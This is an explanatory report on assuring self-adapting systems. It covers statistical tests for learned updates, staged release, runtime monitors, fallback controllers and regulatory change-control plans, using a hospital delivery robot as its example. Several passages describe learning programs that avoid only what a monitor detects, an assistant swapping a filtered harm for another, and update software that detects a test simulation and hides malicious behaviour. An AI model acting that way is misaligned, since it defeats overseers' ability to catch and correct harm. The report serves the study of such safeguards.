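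Their result about fast-running systems concerns the search for the best adaptation, but checking a proposed one is much easier. In their formal model, the requirements are a finite list of inputs with the correct output for each, so a system that runs quickly can also be checked quickly. A maker can therefore let an unreliable method propose changes, as Arya and colleagues do with language models, and use proof only to decide whether to accept them. With this approach, the system may miss better adaptations.

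The gap between the model and the world would remain even with faster computers. In the robot's plan, the step "stop" occurs when somebody is ahead, but the real robot stops only when its detector registers somebody. The overnight update that made the detector worse at recognising people on crutches would leave every state and arrow in the plan unchanged. The proof that the robot never squeezes past a person would still be valid for the model, while the real robot drove towards a patient it had failed to detect. The maker therefore has to record the detector's accuracy as an assumption of the proof and retest it whenever the detector changes.

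## How much evidence justifies accepting a learned change that cannot be proved safe?

When the maker of the hospital robot retrains its obstacle detector, no proof covers the new version, so the maker has to judge it by trials. Trials can support the claim that a particular harm happens less often than a stated limit, with a stated chance that the claim is wrong. They cannot show that the detector never misses a patient. People have to choose the limit and the chance of error, which largely determine how many trials the maker needs.

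### Algorithms that can return "no solution found"

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build such a claim into the learning algorithm. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted probability of failure, δ. If D is the data and a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, the designer has to ensure that

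Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits its data in two and uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the second part, which played no role in choosing the candidate, to calculate an upper limit on g. If that limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "no solution found". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the framework, suggests that the user keep whatever was already in use in that case. An algorithm that rejected everything would satisfy the constraint, so designers also have to check how often theirs finds an improvement.

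In one experiment, three standard methods for predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent.

A second experiment is closer to adaptation after release. Software calculated how much insulin a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and changes to the calculation were not supposed to increase low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed changes that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised it. The algorithm with the safety test never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. It estimated the effect of each new dosing policy from records of the old one, so no patient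 had to try the new doses first.

Thomas and colleagues point out that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. Also, δ limits how often an unsafe change passes, so the share of accepted changes that are unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed changes are unsafe. With δ = 0.05, up to 4.5 of them would pass on average. If half of the ten safe changes also passed, nearly half of all accepted changes could be unsafe (4.5 out of 9.5).

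Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) later applied the framework to small language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, their method never returned an unsafe model. Thirty clean trials are only just enough to support a failure rate below 10 per cent, and another learned model, not people, scored the harm. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompt after release as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may change, for instance because people reword harmful requests to evade detection.

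A learned change can be accepted in part. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old policy known to be safe enough and uses data from that policy to limit how much more likely the new one may be to take any given action. A robot might then use a new corridor somewhat more often than before, but not on every trip. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same.

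### How many trials a claim needs

A standard way to calculate the upper limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If each of n independent trials receives a harm score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is no higher than

observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n)).

Suppose the hospital will accept a new detector if the robot passes too close to people in fewer than 4 per cent of encounters, and that the robot does so in 2 per cent of the trials. The table uses δ = 0.05.

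| Trials | Margin | Upper limit on the true rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 5.9% | Keep the old detector |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 3.2% | Accept the new one |

The two rows have the same observed rate and differ only in the amount of evidence. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of trials, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

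That makes the formula impractical for rare, serious harms. A margin of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion trials. If no harm occurs, a different calculation requires far fewer. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence, the maker needs about 300,000 trials without harm. If one harm occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 474,000.

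A robot that meets 100,000 people a year would need three years to collect that evidence. Drug safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 4,000 of the people the robot meets each year use crutches, collecting enough evidence to make the same claim about them would take 75 years. The encounters also have to be independent, so repeated encounters with the same ten patients provide less evidence than the same number of encounters with different people.

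Counting events more common than injuries, such as late detections, can help. If one late detection in 100 leads to an injury, then 3,000 encounters without a late detection, which support a late-detection rate below 1 in 1,000, also support an injury rate below 1 in 100,000. But the injury estimate depends on the one-in-100 ratio, which would change if the robot became faster or the new detector failed in a different way. For severe harms, the maker may do better to rely on a separate speed limiter that it can prove correct, and to use trials for the remaining risk.

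### Why repeated updates are harder

A test that is adequate for one update may not be adequate for a year of them. Suppose the maker sends out an update every week, all 52 are unsafe, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. This is a worst case, but with only ten unsafe updates the chance would still be about 40 per cent.

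Frequent updates also leave less time to test each version. The robot meets about 1,900 people a week, so a week without harm supports only the claim that it harms fewer than about 1 in 640 of the people it meets. Evidence from earlier weeks is about earlier versions of the detector.

One remedy is to divide a single error allowance among all the tests. If each of the 52 tests has a probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.001, of passing an unsafe update, the chance of any unsafe update passing is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent. Each test then needs 2.3 times as many trials for the same Hoeffding margin, and the number of clean trials required rises from 300,000 to about 695,000. A predetermined change control plan, which a regulator approves along with the product, could set these figures beforehand.

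When nobody knows how many updates there will be, the allowance can shrink with each test. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a schedule that gives the kth test δ ÷ (k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, but with δ = 0.05 the 52nd test receives only about 0.00002. They simulated 2,000 sequences of updates to a numerical program. With only a brief check of each update, 76.5 per cent of the sequences accepted at least one update that brought no improvement. With the shrinking allowance, none did, but testing took 8.9 times as many evaluations.

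However, testing every update at a fixed 5 per cent also produced no errors in that experiment, and it cost slightly less. In a second set of simulations, the shrinking allowance reduced errors from 3–4 per cent of sequences to about 0.2 per cent, but it also rejected more useful updates. Almost all the errors it prevented involved updates that had no effect, not harmful ones. A strict allowance is therefore easier to justify for updates that could injure somebody than for updates that might be pointless. A strict enough allowance stops adaptation altogether, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) acknowledges that its own protocol may decline every change indefinitely.

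Reusing the same small test set causes a related problem, because some changes will score well by luck. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, let small language models revise their own instructions and keep any revision that scored higher on the same 40 questions. Between 30 and 42 per cent of the accepted revisions brought no real improvement, and between 10 and 33 per cent did harm. *PACE* proposes testing each revision with a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and counting only questions that exactly one version answers correctly. The stake grows by half when the new version is right and halves when the old one is. The agent adopts the revision if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the revision is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks the score. That limit applies to each revision separately, so the risk of accepting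 at least one that is no better still grows over a year of updates.

The software that does the testing may change too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) cites a hypothesis-testing agent that was meant to raise false alarms at most 10 per cent of the time. Replacing its language model raised its estimated false-alarm rate from 8.2 to 78 per cent on one benchmark. An acceptance test therefore needs to be reassessed whenever the software that runs it is updated.

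### Gradual decline through approved updates

A series of approved updates can make a system worse even if every test result is correct. Medical researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in simulated software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identified) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) and lost no more than 0.05 on the other.

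They compared several approval policies:

- Fixed: keep the first version for ever.
- Reset: compare each update with the version now in use.
- Baseline: compare each update with the first version.
- Bad Approval Count (BAC): require each update to pass against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving period.

A fifth policy, based on ratios, is similar to BAC but gives a maker that has demonstrated a clear improvement more room for error. Its results were almost the same as BAC's in the simulations below, which show the average specificity of the final version.

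| Policy | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise in turn | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.956 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.958 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.954 |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version, so Reset approved about nine of them, and the software ended up worse on both measures. Baseline prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation, because a version could lose most of the earlier improvements and still beat the first version. BAC did well in all three simulations. Never updating was the worst choice in two of them, which supports the case for letting systems adapt.

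BAC failed when Feng and colleagues simulated changing conditions, in which some proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these, and specificity ended at 0.632, against 0.772 for the version that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that this kind of error control requires data from an unchanging population. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this assumption also fails when the software changes its own data through a feedback loop.

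These results show a gap in the model text for the robot's maker and the hospital. Clause 2 measures small changes from the last assessed version, so they don't escape assessment. But if each assessment allows a small loss from the previous version, the hospital is following the Reset policy. The assessment should also compare the new version with the first approved version and the best one since.

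Tests of a learned change should compare performance with a fixed reference for each category of task separately. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that such a reference limits the total loss in its category, with high probability, to a set tolerance plus estimation error, however many updates follow. In the paper's experiments, a language model repeatedly edited its instructions for several kinds of reasoning task. Without the references, performance in at least one category fell too far in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. With them, this never happened. The loss was not visible in the final version in any of the 13 runs, so an audit at the end would have missed it, although people using the system in the meantime would have encountered it.

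### Staged release and rollback

Staged release means giving a change to a few people or machines first and extending it only if the results are good. The hospital could introduce a new detector in four steps:

1. Run the new detector on the robot's camera images while the old one stays in control, and examine every disagreement.
2. Test the new detector in a closed corridor with staff volunteers, some of them on crutches.
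3. Install it on one robot for 3,000 encounters.
4. Install it on the other robots and keep counting late detections.

The first step puts nobody at extra risk, but unlike the third, it cannot show how people respond when the robot behaves differently. Suppose the new detector makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 encounters. If one robot uses it, there is a 95 per cent chance that the hospital will see a mistake within 3,000 encounters, and if the hospital stops at the first one, only one person will have been exposed to a mistake. If 20 robots receive the detector at once and staff review the results after a week, they can expect about 38 such mistakes.

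Staff will want to check the results before a stage ends. It is always reasonable for them to stop early because somebody was harmed, but moving on early because the results look good makes an unsafe version more likely to pass, unless the test allows for repeated checks, as the betting rule does.

Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, limits the damage from a mistaken approval. The hospital has to keep the old version ready, decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback, and authorise someone on duty to carry it out. After several days of use revealed the problem with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. Rollback does not heal an injured patient, and Wu and colleagues note that it may not recover spent resources or lost opportunities. If an AI agent wrote notes while the faulty version was running, the operator also has to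 find and remove them.

A serious objection to staged release is that the first people to meet the change bear the risk, while others get most of the benefit. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who consent, a visitor walking past the first robot does not know that a trial is under way. Running the trial at night, when only porters are about, would spare the patients but would provide little evidence of how the detector handles people on crutches. The closed corridor is better because volunteers can agree to take part and staff can keep the speed low, but some risk remains in the third step. The trial is itself a change that needs an assessment, and the hospital should put up notices and vary which ward goes first. Delay also harms people if the old detector misses some whom the new one would detect.

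Some harms appear too late for a short trial to detect. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose developer checks its predictions against diagnoses made within 30 months. If the developer updated the software every month, it would release 30 versions before the results for the first were complete. The true result might never be known, because the test changes what patients and doctors do next. Whenever a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

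Patients in the hospital might take two months to stop using a corridor, so a week without problems provides no evidence about that harm. The hospital should record how long each trial lasted and which harms could have appeared in that time, then schedule a later check for the harms that could not. If the robot receives a new version every week, staff may be unable to tell which version made patients avoid the corridor.

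A comparison group helps with this. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller already on sale, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have supported a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems, so they also followed a similar number of patients who had not received the drug. The hospital could likewise leave the robots in one wing on the old version for two months and compare how many patients practise in each wing. Patients in the wing with the old version would wait longer for any improvement.

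## How can safety be checked while the system runs?

Trials before release cannot test the hospital robot with every crowd, wet floor and worn brake, and the robot may retune itself long after the trials end. Some of the checking can move into operation, when current measurements are available. Runtime verification checks whether a system's behaviour, or an updated model of the system, satisfies stated properties while the system operates. It can exclude unsafe settings before the robot adopts them, or hand control to a simpler program before an accident.

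### Checking each option against an updated model

Model checking can calculate probabilities as well as find violations. In quantitative verification at runtime, engineers build a model before release but leave some of its probabilities or rates blank. The managing system fills them in from observation, checks every available configuration against the requirements, and chooses only among those that pass.

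For the hospital robot, one requirement might be

P≤0.02 [F tooClose]

P stands for probability, F means "at some point", and tooClose is true whenever the robot is moving within half a metre of a person. In words, the chance that the robot comes too close to anyone during a trip must be at most 2 per cent.

Suppose the robot can use the main corridor or a longer service corridor, at 0.8 or 1.1 metres per second. Its records show that it comes too close to a person in one encounter in 1,000 at the lower speed and three in 1,000 at the higher. If it meets n people on a trip and the chance of coming too close is p each time, the chance that it does so at least once on the trip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It meets four people in the service corridor. In the main corridor it meets ten on a quiet morning and 25 at visiting time.

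| Configuration | Trip time (seconds) | Chance of coming too close, morning | Chance of coming too close, visiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, 0.8 m/s | 330 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Main corridor, 1.1 m/s | 240 | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Service corridor, 0.8 m/s | 550 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Service corridor, 1.1 m/s | 400 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

In the morning, the fastest option that meets the requirement is the main corridor at 0.8 metres per second. At visiting time that option no longer meets it, so the managing system switches to the service corridor at 1.1 metres per second. The main corridor at 1.1 is always quickest, but the requirement rules it out however much time it would save.

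The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. If the rate of one in 1,000 came from a single close pass in 1,000 encounters, the true rate could easily be one in 400, because a robot with that rate would record at most one close pass in 1,000 encounters 29 per cent of the time. The morning choice would then carry a risk of 2.5 per cent. A more cautious managing system would use the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for each rate. The service corridor at 0.8 metres per second would then be the only permitted option until the robot had more data.

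### An assurance case that the system completes in use

Engineers cannot finish an assurance case before release if part of the evidence concerns a configuration that nobody has chosen yet. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, propose a method called ENTRUST, in which engineers leave marked gaps in the argument and the running system fills them. The first five of its seven stages take place before release:

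1. Engineers model the steps of the feedback loop from reusable templates. They also model the managed system and its environment, with the unknown values left blank.
2. They verify the model of the loop. For example, they prove that it cannot get stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.
3. They fill in a standard argument as far as the evidence allows and leave placeholders for the rest.
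4. They assemble the managing system. A tested program runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into code and then defend the translation.
5. They install the system, preferably in a configuration already known to be safe.

The software performs the other two stages in operation:

6. After a change, it updates the models, checks the requirements again and selects a configuration that passes.
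7. It puts the results into the placeholders and stores that version of the assurance case.

Auditors can later see why the system chose each configuration, and an operator can be asked to approve major changes beforehand.

Calinescu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measured the same property of the ocean. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. Among configurations that met both requirements, it had to choose the one that best balanced energy and speed. If it found none within two seconds of a change, it had to stop. The engineers could prove before release that the vehicle would follow the stopping rule, but whether it met the other requirements depended on how well the sensors were working at the time.

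When one sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one, the software checked 147 combinations of sensors and speeds. It replaced the slow sensor with a faster one that used more energy, and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. With its original configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres during that fault, and seven when two sensors were faulty.

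The second trial used a prototype based on a European broker's currency trading system. It could choose between two suppliers for each of six services, which gave 64 configurations. Each run had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, and its services could take at most five seconds in total. If the software found no acceptable configuration within two seconds, it skipped the step that places an order, so it could not trade on out-of-date information.

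In both trials the software selected a suitable configuration after every simulated change. Checking all the options took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than two for the trading system. Verifying each general property of the loop before release took under 12 minutes. Checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or suppliers, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Two seconds is acceptable for a vehicle that can wait while stationary. The hospital robot would travel 2.2 metres in that time at its usual speed limit, so it could use such a check to choose settings at its dock but not to decide when to brake.

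These are proof-of-concept results from the team that designed the method, and ENTRUST assumes that the requirements and the managed system are already correct. That assumption matters for a duty to the surroundings because the vehicle's requirements cover its measurements, energy and speed, but not other vessels or marine life. An assurance case could therefore be up to date and formally checked yet contain nothing about the people or animals nearby. The hospital would have to add its own requirements, such as one on how many patients still practise in the corridor. The physiotherapists could supply that evidence each week, since the robot's sensors could not.

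### A simple fallback controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance, a design that also suits software nobody can fully verify.

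The design has a primary controller, which may be a person or a learned program, and a much simpler backup controller that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which of them is in control. The version that switches completely from one to the other is called the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule, which in words is:

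command sent = the primary controller's command if the predicted next state is safe, otherwise the backup command

A system can be unsafe before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can prevent a breach for ever. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the system leaves the safe set, because if it waited until the edge of the constraint set, no command could prevent a breach.

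The hospital robot needs v² metres to stop from speed v. It is in the constraint set if it is not touching anyone, and in the safe set if the nearest person is at least v² metres away. At 1.1 metres per second, the safe distance from a person standing still is 1.21 metres. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.11 metres between checks, so it has to brake at 1.32 metres. A person walking towards it at 1 metre per second would cover 2.2 metres while it was braking and 0.1 metres between checks, so it would have to brake at 3.62 metres.

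Each worst-case assumption makes the robot safer but less useful. If it braked whenever anyone was within 3.6 metres, it would hardly move in a busy corridor. Engineers can set the boundary by calculating the safe set before release, which makes each check quick, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks become overcautious when the underlying safety certificates are restrictive. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. This works better under changed conditions, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast becomes more sensitive to errors the further ahead it extends.

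The designers of Auto GCAS used pilots' judgement to set its timing. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot explained that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

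As with a separate speed limiter, engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the primary controller changes, because it covers only the monitor and the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The proof also depends on the monitor's inputs being produced in the same way, so the hospital robot's monitor should not rely on the obstacle detector, which an overnight update can change. It could use a separate laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object without identifying it.

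Sometimes no simple backup controller performs well enough. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. This approach widens the choice of backup, but safety then depends on the checks.

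### Monitoring programs that learn and language-model agents

A monitor can also help train the program it restrains. In *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018) propose a monitor that blocks an action if it predicts a breach, then lowers the learning program's reward so that the program avoids similar actions. They have not tested the design. The program may learn to avoid only what the monitor detects, just as the booking assistant tested by Williams and colleagues replaced a filtered harm with a different one.

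AI agents are often hard to check because each step is harmless by itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts a pan on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. A rule that responds only after the stove has been unattended for ten minutes is too late. The paper's monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recordings of earlier runs, it estimates how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

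Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a language-model agent doing simulated household tasks. The monitor could stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's instructions.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop below a 0.3 probability of staying safe | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
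| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

For every 100 tasks, the strictest setting prevented about 38 unsafe outcomes but reduced the number of completed tasks by 49. Warnings left the agent far more useful, but it could ignore them. The better choice depends on the harm: stopping too often may be justified when the risk is a fire in an occupied building.

The same monitor gave mixed results with a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe driving and warned of every violation in seven test scenarios. But the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, and each calculation took about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning was useless. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds' notice, but the false-alarm rate reached 100 per cent.

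Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 recordings, but the statistical guarantee they discuss would need at least 185. The larger problem for systems that adapt is that the monitor's model stays fixed during operation. If the agent gains new memories or receives a new language model, the monitor still predicts the old agent's behaviour. The operator would have to record new runs and rebuild the monitor's model after each material change.

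### When the requirements change

A system's requirements can also change during use. In a body sensor network, a central unit collects readings from sensors on a patient. A monitor might check the requirement that, after each request, the thermometer replies within two seconds and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that. If the patient's condition worsens, staff may add a glucose sensor, which changes the requirement. The usual way to update the monitor is to delete it and start a new one. The new monitor has no record of the replies that have already arrived, so it cannot check readings until the next round.

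In *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023) avoid this gap by editing the monitor while it runs. The monitor is a small diagram of states, such as "waiting for the thermometer" and "waiting for the pulse sensor", with an error state for a missed deadline. Adding the glucose sensor inserts a state, and the monitor keeps its place in the sequence. The edit joins the same queue as sensor events, so the monitor checks everything that happened before the edit against the old requirement.

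On a small microcontroller, editing a monitor took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 for replacing it. Processing an event took 0.13 milliseconds, and the monitors for the nine requirements tested each used 355 to 1,136 bytes of memory. The monitors classified all 180 test recordings correctly, but the requirements stayed the same throughout those tests. Carwehl and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers after a requirement changed, so they could only demonstrate that case on one sensor network with one requirement.

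Saving four milliseconds would make no difference to the hospital robot, but keeping the monitor's record of earlier events could. For example, the robot might have a minute to start moving after a fire alarm, and the hospital might shorten this to 20 seconds when the alarm has already been sounding for 30 and the robot has not moved. An edited monitor would report a breach immediately, but a replacement would have no record of the alarm.

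Carwehl and colleagues leave the decision to change a requirement to a person. This matters because relaxing a requirement can remove a breach without changing what the robot does. Under the model text, if relaxing a requirement would materially increase the risk to any group, a named person must accept the increase and record why.

### Simulating a change before applying it

A simulation can sometimes reveal that a new setting is leading towards danger before a robot adopts it, while a monitor can detect this once the setting is in use. *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) considers two different robots carrying a load together as an obstacle approaches. Each robot sends live data and a simplified model of itself to a remote computer, which simulates their joint manoeuvre faster than real time. A safety evaluator then compares the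 result with the robots' safety goals. If it approves the manoeuvre, the robots carry it out together. If no option meets the goals, they enter a fail-safe mode.

The simulation can run fast enough only if it is simple, so each model covers one concern, such as timing or communication. Cioroaica and colleagues also worry about malicious software hidden in an update. Such software might detect the simulation because it passes through the same state more often than real time would allow, and then hide its malicious behaviour until the test ended. They hope that narrow, simplified models would make the simulation harder to detect, but they have not tested the method experimentally.

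The hospital could simulate the robot at its proposed new speed by replaying a week of recorded corridor traffic. This would show where the robot could not stop in time. But the recorded patients would walk exactly as they did before, so the simulation would not show them starting to avoid the corridor unless somebody had built that reaction into it.

### Assuring the monitor

A monitor is also software, so it needs its own evidence that it works. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and when danger is rare, even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital robot has 100,000 encounters in a year, 100 of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of dangers and wrongly stops the robot in 1 per cent of safe encounters will catch 99 dangers and make 999 unnecessary stops. With about ten false alarms for every real one, staff may switch the monitor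 off, as the F-16 pilot predicted.

Faulty inputs can make a monitor dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests the equipment it relies on and does not start a recovery if that equipment has failed. Other checks confirm that each component is still sending a regular "heartbeat" signal and that readings fall within a plausible range. These checks could need checking too, but the final check can be simple enough to test exhaustively. In the robot, it might be a timer that applies the brakes if the monitor's heartbeat stops.

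Checking safety at runtime still requires some trust in the checking tools. ENTRUST relies on tests of its platform and the long track record of the two model checkers it uses, which is reasonable evidence while the platform stays the same. If the maker updates the platform or lets the monitor adjust its own limits, the monitor has adapted and needs to be assessed like any other part of the robot.

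A monitor can also be wrong when conditions no longer match its model. On a wet floor, where the robot slows at only 0.3 metres per second squared, it would need 2.02 metres to stop instead of 1.21, so the monitor would switch too late every time. The robot can widen the boundary if its measured braking distance grows, but it might not do so in time after a sudden spill. The maker should therefore set the original boundary for the worst floor the robot may drive on.

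### When stopping is not safe

A fallback needs a safe state to bring the system to. For cars and delivery robots, this can often be a stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that backup controllers for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, aim for a circle the aircraft can fly repeatedly without hitting anything, while a spacecraft might aim for a safe orbit.

The hospital robot can stop safely in an open corridor, but in a doorway it might block an emergency bed. Before the robot entered a doorway, its monitor would have to check that it could leave on the other side. Hobbs and colleagues call this viability, which means that no action may remove the last safe option. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole journeys by checking whether a command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted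 areas and keep within its remaining budget. The robot could also reject a command that would leave it too little charge to reach a parking bay.

Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) describes a small passenger vehicle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close. This rule is safe at speed, but in a busy area the vehicle might never set off again. It needs a second set of rules for starting from a standstill, which require it to check that people have noticed it and to move slowly into gaps. The vehicle may select which set to use, but Fraunhofer's Mario Trapp thinks engineers should decide whether the risk under each is acceptable.

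A jet engine in flight may have no harmless option. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues discuss surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. The engine normally keeps a margin of 6.6 per cent from surge, but a margin of 1 per cent might be acceptable if the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. They propose software that would calculate new limits in flight. They acknowledge that a faulty sensor or a poor prediction could make the software set the wrong limits, and that changing the limits while the engine is running could make its output jump.

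The hospital can prepare more simply for a fire alarm that sounds while the robot is in an escape route, because it knows this may happen. The maker could supply a second, tested set of limits that lets the robot pass closer to people, at walking pace, until it is out of the way. Patients on crutches would bear most of the extra risk, so the hospital should decide before there is a fire whether to accept it.

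## How do regulators approve changes in advance?

Medical devices and aircraft need official approval before they go into service, as do cars in many countries. Regulators must then decide how to handle changes to the approved product. US medical regulators can approve a list of future changes along with the device. Aviation authorities approve fixed versions and have largely put off dealing with systems that learn in service. Vehicle regulators approve the maker's procedure for handling updates and increasingly require reports of what happens on the road.

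### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Under the ordinary US rules, the maker of a high-risk medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Most other devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Their makers have to apply again only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters what the device is for.

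Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts of the December 2024 edition, which explains each at length. The guidance is advice, and only the statute and regulations bind makers.

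The hospital's delivery robot would probably not count as a medical device, because carrying linen and medicines is neither diagnosis nor treatment. If it did, a plan for raising its top speed might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the maker supplies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it may happen, whether people or software carry it out, and whether it applies to every device | Software may raise the limit from 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second, at night only, on each robot separately |
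| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedure for each change | Brake tests at 1.3 metres per second on the most slippery permitted floor |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and how the tests control the risks | Faster deliveries, against a greater risk to people who cannot step aside |

The December 2024 guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. This sensibly guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found when each update had to match only its predecessor. The protocol should also state that the maker will record and not release any change that fails its tests. However, the maker may retest if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a change will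 pass by chance.

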